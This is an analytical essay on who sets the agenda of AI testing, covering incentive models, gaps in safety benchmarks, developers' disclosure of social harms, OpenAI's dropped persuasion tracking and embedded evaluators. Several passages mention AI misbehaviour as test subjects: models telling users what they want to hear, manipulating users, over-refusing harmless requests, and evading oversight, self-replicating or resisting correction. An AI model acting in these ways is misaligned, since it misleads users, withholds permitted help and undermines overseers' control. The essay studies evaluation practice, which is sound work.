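Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built this kind of model to explain local spending. A school superintendent, for example, proposes a budget, and voters either approve it or fall back on an amount set by law. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the superintendent wants to spend as much as possible, perhaps from a sincere belief in education. They found that the worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the superintendent can get them to approve. Oregon law tied each district's fallback to a figure based on its spending in 1916, so they predicted that districts with a low figure would spend more, other things being equal. They were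 still developing a test of this prediction when they published.

The AI equivalent of the superintendent would be a large developer that wants tests so demanding that smaller rivals can't afford them. The table shows what a regulator who wants 60 would end up accepting from each kind of developer:

| Strictness without a deal | Proposals the regulator would accept | Result if the developer wants 15 | Result if the developer wants 100 |
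|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 15 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 to 100 | 15 | 100 |
| 40 | 40 to 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 60 | 60 only | 60 | 60 |

These results assume that there is one proposer and one vote, that each side knows what the other wants, and that neither can change the fallback during the talks. They also assume that the regulator cares only about how far the outcome is from 60.

If the regulator can amend the proposal and the developer has to comply, the result is 60. If the developer can still walk away, it will choose the fallback of 10 over anything above 20, so the regulator can get at most 20 by amending. The right to amend therefore does little for the regulator under a voluntary agreement, especially one that gives government testers access to an unreleased model, which the developer could withhold. A stricter fallback would help the regulator more.

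Lawmakers can also let people other than developers propose tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that under the EU's AI Act, a board and a scientific panel are supposed to contribute to the development of benchmarks. Benchmarks will also help determine which general-purpose models the EU classifies as posing systemic risk, so anyone who designs them has some influence over which companies face additional rules.

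McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved a more famous theorem, in which whoever controls the agenda has even more power. When policies differ in several respects at once, a chair who controls the sequence of majority votes can generally reach any outcome. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three voters and four policies. From best to worst, the first voter ranks the policies *z, w, x, y*; the second, *x, y, z, w*; and the third, *y, z, w, x*. Starting from *z*, the chair proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and each proposal wins by two votes to one. The voters end up with *w*, although all three prefer *z*.

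McKelvey assumed that voters don't look ahead. Ali and colleagues show that even when voters do look ahead, a chair who can adapt each proposal to the last vote may get the same result, but usually not when the policies differ in only one or two respects. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, add that it is much easier to move voters towards the centre than away from it.

The theorem fits AI testing less well than Romer and Rosenthal's model. It requires a series of votes and a majority whose preferences run in a circle. A single regulator with consistent preferences has no such circle for the chair to exploit, and the order of the tests doesn't change an average score. The theorem might matter on a standards committee that votes on one proposal after another.

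### Effort follows the score

A test can change what developers do even if no regulator looks at it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents could be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

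Suppose a safety team has ten weeks to divide between teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, which a benchmark measures, and finding out whether users are coming to rely on the model too much, which no benchmark measures. Suppose also that the value of the work is the weeks spent on the first task multiplied by the weeks spent on the second, so neither is useful without the other. With no bonus at stake, the team is happy to follow instructions and spend five weeks on each, for a value of 25. If the company pays a bonus for the benchmark score, each week spent on reliance reduces the team's bonus, so the team spends all ten weeks on refusals and the value falls to zero. A larger bonus might lead the team to work twelve weeks instead of ten, but the value would still be zero because none of that time would go to reliance.

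Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this. If a task that nobody can measure is essential, and workers can freely move their effort between tasks, the best bonus is none at all. In less extreme cases, some bonus may be worthwhile. Leaving out measurement error, their formula comes to

reward = *B*₁ − *d* · *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and *d* is how many unmeasured hours each measured hour displaces. If the values are 10 and 8 and *d* is one half, the right reward is 6, not 10. If an unmeasured hour is worth 24, the reward falls to −2, and the company should discourage the measured work. But *d* can also be negative, because work on one task can make the other easier. A team that builds good tools for examining conversations in order to study refusals may find it easier to study reliance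 as well. With *d* at minus one half and the original values, the reward should rise to 14.

In the original model, an employer sets the pay and can lower it. A benchmark's author pays nobody, and the rewards come from customers, investors and journalists who read the scores. None of them can reduce the incentive alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, seems more practical. An AI developer could have a separate team study reliance and never judge that team by benchmark scores.

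Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt this theory to the design of benchmarks. Their designer decides how much each question counts towards the total, knowing that a developer will then invest wherever the total is cheapest to raise. For a benchmark with a single question, the best weight is

*v* = *w* · *x* / (*x* + *r* · *s*)

where *w* is how much society values progress on the question, *x* is how much progress a given effort buys, *s* is how much the score varies by luck, and *r* is how much the developer dislikes risk. If *w* is 10, *x* is 4 and *r* is 1, a fairly steady score with *s* = 1 gets a weight of 8. A very noisy one with *s* = 12 gets only 2.5, because a cautious developer won't invest much in a score that might not reflect its work.

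A designer therefore has an honest reason to give little weight to an important risk that is hard to measure. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning still applies, because developers may shift effort from that risk to the questions that carry more weight.

For several questions, Haupt and colleagues replace *x* with a table *M* that also records how far work on one question improves the answers to another. The best weights become *v* = (*M* + *r*Σ)⁻¹*Mw*, where Σ holds the noise, and the progress developers make is *Mv*. A question that nobody asks has a weight of zero, so any progress on it must come from work on the questions that count. For example, effort that raises a measured score by 4 points might also raise an unmeasured quality by 1, even though nobody is trying to improve it. If the spillover is −1 instead, the benchmark makes that quality worse.

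Most benchmarks give every question the same weight. Haupt and colleagues examined which improvements equal weighting rewards in OLMES, a collection of standard multiple-choice benchmarks. For about half of the questions, the cheapest way to improve was fine-tuning on example answers. For 14%, it was more pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Those questions cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as the fine-tuning ones. Equal weights would therefore encourage developers to work on whatever fine-tuning can improve. The researchers also used a survey of 1,500 workers to judge which improvements people would want. By that standard, every mathematics question was a less desirable target for improvement than at least one general-knowledge question.

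Those estimates come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and the survey covered only workers' wishes. The theory also assumes a single benchmark designer, while real developers can choose which benchmarks to enter. Most importantly, Haupt and colleagues calculated what a developer would do to maximise its score but did not observe any developer doing it.

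Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarks and concluded that benchmarks continuously influence how developers train and fine-tune models. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. That shows how much a score can be worth to a company, but not what other work OpenAI gave up to get it. OpenAI also built its political bias test partly for training, which is more direct evidence that evaluations influence developers' work.

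*SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 model releases from six companies between October 2025 and October 2026, and found that they reported results on 26 public coding benchmarks. In 24 of these, the task states what the program should do, and the grading checks whether the model achieved it. None of the 26 had public documentation describing tasks in which the model must judge whether the requested behaviour is a good idea. Good programmers do make this judgement, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict that AI developers neglect it. The survey can't confirm that they do, because it counted tests and not engineers' time.

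### What if scores on different tests move together?

If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, leaving a test out should rarely change the ranking. Work to raise one score would also tend to raise the others, and a model like A, with two scores of 90 and one of 40, would be rare.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Its findings on capabilities mostly support the objection. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other, so dropping one such test would probably lose little information about the general order. But the models with published sizes ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and models that differ so much are easier to rank consistently. A buyer can't use this kind of agreement to tell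 which of 13 nearly equal models is best.

The objection may also have been stronger in the past. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites Hardt's observation that model rankings were surprisingly stable across datasets in the era of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. In modern benchmarks that combine many language tasks, adding weak models can reorder the leaderboard.

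The objection largely fails for safety. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, for bias and for detecting unsafe content often disagreed with other benchmarks that had the same label. Some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. They don't conclude that these tests are bad, since a concept like bias may have many separate parts. But if it does, one bias test can't substitute for another, and a developer can affect the verdict by choosing which test to use.

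The clearest conflict is between refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal, which means turning down harmless ones. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. A ranking based only on refusing harmful requests would favour overcautious models, and a developer that trained for it could easily make its model less useful to someone with an innocent medical question. This looks like the harmful kind of spillover in Haupt and colleagues' model, although a correlation across AI models can't show how training would change any one of them.

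A safety benchmark can be misleading even when it agrees closely with other tests. One item in BBQ, a bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model can get it wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Someone checking coverage would count bias as tested, although the score may mostly duplicate the reasoning results.

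The form of a test also affects its results. Agreement between two benchmarks was better predicted by whether both used an AI model to grade free-form answers than by whether they claimed to measure the same thing. A designer can therefore change the ranking by changing the grading, even if the topic stays the same.

Correlations are also less useful when a decision depends on a threshold. A company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what the model can do, which its rank among other models doesn't show. If every model gets better at both coding and biology, a coding test may perfectly predict how the models rank in biology, but the company still couldn't tell from it when the best model can help someone make a weapon.

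Nobody can calculate how well existing benchmarks predict a harm that no benchmark measures, such as users gradually handing over their judgement to AI, because a correlation requires scores for both the benchmarks and the harm. A developer might hope that its work on other problems also reduces such a harm, but it would have to test for that harm to find out.

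## Which AI risks the existing tests leave out

If somebody controls the agenda of AI testing, we should expect the tests to have large gaps that follow a pattern. Three research teams have tried to measure these gaps by looking at how familiar the risks in safety benchmarks are, how many benchmark questions deal with dangers on a European list, and how much developers disclose about harms to society. All three found large gaps, although some of their best-known numbers are weaker evidence than they seem.

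### Familiar and unfamiliar risks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by whether people who test AI for safety are aware of the risk each one tests, and whether researchers understand that risk. The four resulting classes take their names from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary, about "known knowns" and "unknown unknowns".

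| Class | Meaning | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Researchers have seen the harm and have an established way to test for it | 170 | ToxiGen, which uses set prompts to check for toxic text |
| Known unknowns | Researchers expect the harm but don't know what form it will take | 33 | Jade, which searches for new ways around a model's safeguards |
| Unknown knowns | Specialists in another field understand the problem, but safety testers overlook it | 5 | CARNOVEL, which puts self-driving systems in situations unlike their training |
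| Unknown unknowns | Nobody foresaw the harm | 2 | LLMArena, in which several models interact |

The five researchers sorted the benchmarks themselves. One classified each benchmark, another checked the result, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They describe their exact counts as indicative, which seems right because many of the decisions were close. For example, they put HarmBench among the known unknowns and JailbreakBench among the known knowns, although both test whether a model can resist attempts to make it do something harmful.

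The last class could hardly have been large, because a risk is no longer unforeseen once somebody writes a test for it. A benchmark belongs there only if it revealed something its designers weren't looking for. In one of the two cases, researchers had a language model write the test questions and discovered, among other things, that models tell users what they want to hear. Another reason to doubt the class of overlooked risks is that one of its five entries, a 2017 paper on children's rights and big data, doesn't appear to be a benchmark.

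The classes don't separate mild harms from grave ones, so the 170 known knowns don't show that benchmarks ignore catastrophic risks. The known knowns include WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and Cybench and CVE-Bench, which test hacking.

Yu and colleagues found their benchmarks by searching major conferences and a preprint library for English-language papers that mentioned a benchmark and at least one safety-related term. After coding 160, they found nothing new in further batches, and they continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to learn what kinds of benchmark exist, but the sample isn't random and leaves out the tests that companies run privately.

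Their figures on how the benchmarks work are more useful for finding gaps. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 rely on a fixed dataset and 143 on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 72 come with a clear statement of the risks they don't cover.

Tests that rely on single exchanges miss harms that build up over many replies, whatever the subject. Each reply may look fine on its own while a chatbot slowly encourages a delusion or wins a user's trust and then exploits it, or while a user gradually hands over their judgement to it. More single-exchange questions on these subjects wouldn't help much, because the harm only appears when someone looks at the replies together.

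Scores of this kind also leave out how many people a failure affects. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark about US teenagers who seek mental-health support from chatbots to show what a fuller test could look like. In the most serious scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, so an ordinary pass rate would have made them look equally safe. But the researchers estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate depends on rough assumptions about usage.

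### Questions about escaping human control

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that could make a model dangerous on a large scale. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, took these as a checklist and had an AI model match them with 194,955 benchmark questions. One question could count towards several items. These are some of the totals:

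| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up ("hallucination") | More than 100,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Unreliable performance | About 36,000 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Pursuing power or resisting correction | 15 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
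| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The zeros for the last three mostly follow from the choice of benchmarks, though they look alarming because all three feature in scenarios where people lose control of an AI system. The questions came from six collections. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, supplied 59% of them, and BBQ, the bias benchmark, supplied 30%. The rest came from CommonsenseQA, BIG-Bench Hard, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. All six consist of questions with set answers, which can't show whether a model would copy itself to another computer. To test that, someone has to give the model access to computers and watch what it does.

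Prandi and colleagues picked the six tests after reviewing public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They dropped tests of coding and mathematics because these had little direct relevance to safety, and added Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the documents mentioned. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic used biosecurity tests from SecureBio, but left them out of the count. Including them would presumably have raised the figure of 17 for weapons.

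The size of the collection is misleading too. The standard MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, but Prandi and colleagues counted 115,700. The difference appears to be mostly practice questions from other datasets, which are included in MMLU's public download but don't count toward the scores developers report. Removing them would lower the total for hallucination, because the AI judge generally treated factual questions as tests of hallucination, but any count that was already zero would stay at zero.

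The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions. A sample of that size would contain hardly any questions on the rarest subjects, so the agreement is little evidence of how well the judge recognised them. Some of its labels look wrong. It labelled about 1,850 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, although the exam consists of difficult academic questions. Mistakes like this overstate coverage, so they don't weaken the evidence that the gaps exist.

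Counting loosely related questions also hides how few address some risks directly. Prandi and colleagues grouped the checklist items into four broad risks and found that 88% of all questions were relevant to harmful manipulation. Most of those were about hallucination and bias, and only the 642 in the table, or 0.3% of the total, concerned manipulation itself. Loss of control had 844 questions, but 813 of them concerned misalignment with human values, leaving 31 on other aspects of the risk. Most of the 813 came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories.

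Prandi and colleagues knew that companies also commission specialised tests from groups such as METR and Apollo Research, often in confidence, but argued that confidential tests aren't part of any standard system of public accountability. That seems fair, because a regulator who had only the scores from these six benchmarks would know nothing about a model's ability to evade oversight. But the zeros can't show that nobody tests for it, or even that no public test exists.

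Public tests do exist for several of these dangers. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them under the same four broad risks, and ran them on 18 models. They reworded each item in several ways and also placed it in a simulated work situation, with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish the task. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points, so a model that looks safe on one version of a question may fail on another.

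Seven of the nine developers on the dashboard got their lowest score for harmful manipulation, the risk that had seemed best covered in the earlier count. The four risks have different benchmarks, so the manipulation tests may be harder. Still, the low scores suggest that tens of thousands of questions about facts and stereotypes are a poor substitute for a few hundred about manipulation.

Emmerson and colleagues say that their coverage is uneven and that some harms may be missing. They describe loss of control as resulting from deception, power-seeking or misalignment, and don't mention self-replication or automated AI research. Developers can go further than public benchmarks allow. OpenAI, for example, simulated its own coding tasks to look for serious misbehaviour by a model at work, which is much closer to what is needed to test oversight.

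Automated AI research is especially hard for outsiders to test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that builds benchmarks, suggests that a comprehensive set of such tests could give early warning of runaway progress. But it notes that the most important research happens inside companies that outsiders can't see into, and that a realistic test would need a lot of expensive computing.

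Epoch AI also points out that tests before release don't show the most a model will be able to do if it can improve at a task through repeated attempts. One of the group's own benchmarks has models play a long board game repeatedly to see whether they get better. So far they have shown little or no improvement, but if that changes, a model might become more dangerous after passing its tests.

### What developers report about social harms

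A benchmark provides evidence about a model only if somebody runs it and publishes the result. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored the reporting on seven kinds of social impact from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no mention, 1 a vague remark, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand how the evaluation worked.

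| Impact | Launch reports with nothing on it | Outside evaluations recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% | 386 |
| Energy use and emissions | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Each outside evaluation in the table is one source's result for one model, so a single paper can account for many of them.

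Developers averaged 0.77 and outside researchers 2.64, partly because of how the scores were recorded. A launch report got a zero for each impact it skipped, whereas outside researchers who tested only for bias seem to have received a score for bias and no score for the other six impacts. The 186 launch reports alone average about 0.56, so the 0.77 probably includes evaluations that developers published later. Without the zeros, the average for launch reports rises to about 1.7. Outside researchers still explain their work more fully, but the gap is closer to one point than two.

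These scores measure how much was disclosed, not the quality of the testing, so a poor test described in full gets a 3 and an excellent test that a company kept private gets a 0. Readers of the reports can't use undisclosed results either.

Moderation labour is the work of labelling training data and screening out disturbing material, often for low pay. Only 15 of the 186 launch reports (8%) mentioned it. When a developer reports nothing about bias or hate speech, outsiders can run their own tests, but they can do very little about labour because they would need to know whom the company hired and on what terms.

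Developers used to disclose more. Their average fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025. The earlier figure covers only four models, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies, which a changing mix of developers can't explain. For example, Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

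In the third quarter of 2025 the average rose back to 0.66, and the score for bias more than tripled, from 0.32 to 1.09. Energy use and emissions fell further, to 0.18, and labour stayed at zero. That quarter had only 11 models, and Reuel and colleagues were collecting reports while it was still under way. The rise might be the start of a recovery or just reflect which companies released a model that summer.

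Reuel and colleagues also left out joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, because these covered subjects such as biosecurity. Even exhaustive testing of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons therefore doesn't raise a developer's score. As a result, the study's data can't show whether developers do too little testing overall or have moved their effort from social harms to catastrophic ones.

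Their results are consistent with those of Prandi and colleagues, who found tens of thousands of questions about bias, because many questions can exist without many developers using them. BBQ provided 96% of the bias questions in the six collections, but only two of the five companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had reported using it. Bias therefore looks like one of the best-tested AI risks when measured by the number of questions, even though most developers say nothing about it in their reports.

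### Who builds the benchmarks

AI research has for some time depended on a few institutions for its test material. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) traced which datasets machine-learning researchers used and found that many research communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer of them. By June 2021, datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of the uses they recorded.

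This doesn't seem to have changed much. In the material that Prandi and colleagues collected in 2025, 89% of the questions came from two benchmarks assembled by 15 people, seven for MMLU and eight for BBQ. Four of MMLU's authors also worked on HarmBench, and two of BBQ's worked on CrowS-Pairs, another bias benchmark.

When a small group decides what to test, it can easily pass on its own blind spots. BBQ covers nine characteristics, such as race and gender, and reflects a mainly Western idea of what counts as bias. A developer that relies on it will tend to miss prejudices that matter elsewhere, and gaps between languages add to the problem. The BBQ team need not have intended this, since they wrote one benchmark and other people treated it as the standard test.

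Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks from many different teams. But of the 23 benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues listed as the most used by the five companies, only three (BBQ, TruthfulQA and SecureBio's tests) were mainly about safety. At most two of the companies used each of these, while all five used MMLU. The people who choose among existing benchmarks may therefore have more influence over what gets tested than the people who write them.

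More contributors wouldn't necessarily fill the gaps. Humanity's Last Exam has hundreds, but Prandi and colleagues found no questions in it about evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. Its organisers had asked for hard academic questions, and contributors submitted them.

Reuel and colleagues found that outside researchers mostly evaluate popular models from the United States, followed by China. This is understandable, since more people use those models, but someone who relies on a less popular model may find no independent evidence about it.

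### Why particular risks go untested

Public tests are common where a computer can score a single answer, and rare where testers would need long conversations, a realistic working environment or information that only the developer has. Cost alone could produce this pattern, so each gap in testing needs its own explanation.

Cost may explain the shortage of long conversations. A benchmark with one prompt and one reply is cheap to run and easy to repeat, while a long conversation can go in many directions and somebody has to judge all of it. The benchmark on teenagers' mental health suggests that researchers can overcome this obstacle. Five academics at two universities built it as a demonstration, and it included conversations in which a teenager gradually reveals a problem. Its weak point was the grading, since the AI grader exactly matched an expert on only 77% of 30 sample judgements. But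 evaluators accept imperfect grading on other subjects, so this doesn't seem like a good enough reason to give up on testing long conversations.

For biological and chemical weapons, the danger of publishing the questions probably explains much of the shortage. OpenAI and Anthropic have used SecureBio's tests, and outside groups have worked with developers to test models for biosecurity risks. This fits the idea that the questions are kept secret to protect the public, because developers still run the tests and share them with trusted outsiders. The danger of publishing is a weaker explanation for the shortage of tests for loss of control, because a question about whether a model would deceive its supervisors wouldn't help a terrorist.

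The obstacles Epoch AI names to testing for automated AI research are real, but the developers could reduce them. They have the computers and know what realistic research looks like, and giving outside testers access to some of both would remove much of the difficulty. The test is too expensive for outsiders, but its price depends partly on the companies whose models would be tested.

MMLU, an exam from 2021, was designed to test knowledge, so its designers shouldn't be blamed for leaving out self-replication. The EU Code now lists self-replication as a risk, so developers who don't test for it can no longer say that nobody has raised it.

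Energy use is the clearest case of developers choosing to disclose less. Meta's launch reports scored an average of 2.75 out of 3 on energy and emissions, while OpenAI's averaged 0.29 and Anthropic's averaged zero. All three companies could afford the measurements. Tools for estimating emissions exist, and several developers published figures in 2022 and then stopped, so the decline can't be explained by ignorance or the lack of a measure.

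Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One of them said that environmental questions had become sensitive, and that companies worried about their image "just don't report anything." That is one person's view, and companies may have other reasons. Energy figures can reveal how much computing went into a model, which a company may want to hide from competitors. Some companies also rent computers from providers that won't say exactly where the machines are, which makes emissions harder to work out. But a company could still publish a rough estimate, as some used to.

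Another interviewee from a for-profit developer said that bias gets reasonable attention but isn't a priority, and that the company downplays it "given the current political climate". This is direct evidence that a company kept quiet about a risk for political reasons, but it comes from one anonymous person, and "downplay" could mean that the company ran fewer tests or just that it talked about them less. Reporting on bias also rose in the same quarter as the interviews, which is slight evidence against the idea that the whole industry was keeping quiet for political reasons.

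A third interviewee said that bias depends so much on context that "there are no evals for them." BBQ and many similar benchmarks do exist, but the interviewee may have meant that none of them is good enough. There is some reason to distrust them, since BBQ scores correlate more strongly with reasoning ability than with scores on other bias benchmarks. But companies publish many other scores with similar weaknesses, so this is a weak reason not to publish bias scores.

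Tests cover sensitive content better than the other social harms because of companies' priorities. Several interviewees said that companies concentrate on it, and one said this was because business customers worry that toxic output will damage their reputation, while bias and unequal performance seem less likely to do so. A company that ranks risks this way, however sincerely, is ranking them by the damage they could do to the company and its customers, which may be very different from the damage they do to everyone else. Another interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us."

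Moderation labour is the hardest omission to justify. Reuel and colleagues attribute the omission partly to a lack of reliable methods, yet they list three established sets of standards for judging this kind of work, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. A developer could report how many people it or its contractors employ, in which countries and at what pay, without new scientific methods. Cost is not much of an obstacle either, at least for the larger companies.

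The interviewees who discussed the subject said it deserved more attention, but the lack of attention doesn't prove that anyone suppressed it. They described neglect rather than a manager turning down a proposal. The workers are often contractors in other countries, with no obvious way to get a question about their conditions into a developer's report. One interviewee from a non-profit developer thought the field needed ways for people without technical training to turn their experiences into something evaluators could use.

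## Decisions by companies and governments to add, drop or limit a question

The developers who spoke to Reuel and colleagues about missing tests mostly described neglect, which is hard to blame on anyone in particular. In other cases, a company or government is known to have added, dropped or narrowed a question. These cases better test the premise that identifiable parties control what gets left out, because the company or government usually gave a reason, and others could object or ask the question themselves.

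### OpenAI stops rating persuasion

OpenAI uses a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI rated its major models from low to critical on each. In August 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for the other three, so persuasion alone accounted for the model's overall rating of medium.

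In February 2025, OpenAI kept the model behind its "deep research" tool out of its API, the service that lets other companies build on its models, while it reconsidered how to assess the risks of persuasion. On April 15 it published a new framework under which it no longer tracked persuasion. The system card for its next major model, o3, came out a day later and covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI added the deep research models to the API in June.

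OpenAI explained the change with five criteria. A tracked risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet the criteria and that it would handle this risk in other ways, such as banning political manipulation in its usage rules and investigating influence campaigns.

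Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and for people living under authoritarian governments.

OpenAI knew about the risk, had a way to measure it and had already paid to do so, so none of these explains the missing test. The remaining innocent explanation is that OpenAI considered the risk a lower priority, which is harder to judge. OpenAI published the criteria in the same document in which it dropped persuasion, so outsiders can't tell whether the criteria led to the decision or the other way round.

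The criteria are reasonable for a list of emergencies, because a company has time to correct a harm that builds up slowly and can be reversed. But if nobody measures slow harms for that reason, the need to correct them may go unnoticed.

OpenAI may have dropped persuasion because it was getting in the way of products. The order of events fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with OpenAI having found its persuasion tests unhelpful and said so. Whatever the motive, OpenAI made the decision alone, and the objectors could not reverse it. OpenAI followed the same priorities when it later rated GPT-5.6 for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk.

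### Who paid for FrontierMath

Companies can also influence which questions AI evaluations ask by paying for them. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. After that announcement, Epoch AI disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

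OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and it was preparing a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see. Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, reported that six mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's privileged access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch.

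When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it, and it scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have given its version more computing time, and the set of problems had changed.

Difficult mathematics problems are expensive to commission, and without OpenAI's money Epoch AI's benchmark might have been much smaller or not existed at all. Nobody kept a question off the agenda, but the payment gave OpenAI an early look at a test that its competitors would also be judged by. Because the funding was secret, the people writing the questions could not object to this arrangement. Epoch AI could easily have addressed that problem by telling them who was paying before they started.

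### What outside evaluators may examine

A contract with an outside evaluator can rule out questions in advance. OpenAI had published some of the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers before autumn 2026, when it and Anthropic began letting "embedded" evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes this as access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators watch a model develop during training, talk to staff and identify the company's blind spots.

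Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic is paying for the work itself, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better and doesn't yet exist. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed financial and operational independence from the company being evaluated among the qualities an evaluator needs. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's money, but it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

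The same update announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had begun to get employee-like access at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got company equipment and desks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

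On November 5, METR published two documents that show how these rights work in practice. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which outsiders had found nearly impossible to test. It reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

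In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that used redactions to protect its image would probably have tried to remove that second judgment.

Readers still can't check most of the evidence. Information that would help competitors is commercially valuable as well as dangerous, and the public can't tell which of these reasons led to a particular redaction. But METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters.

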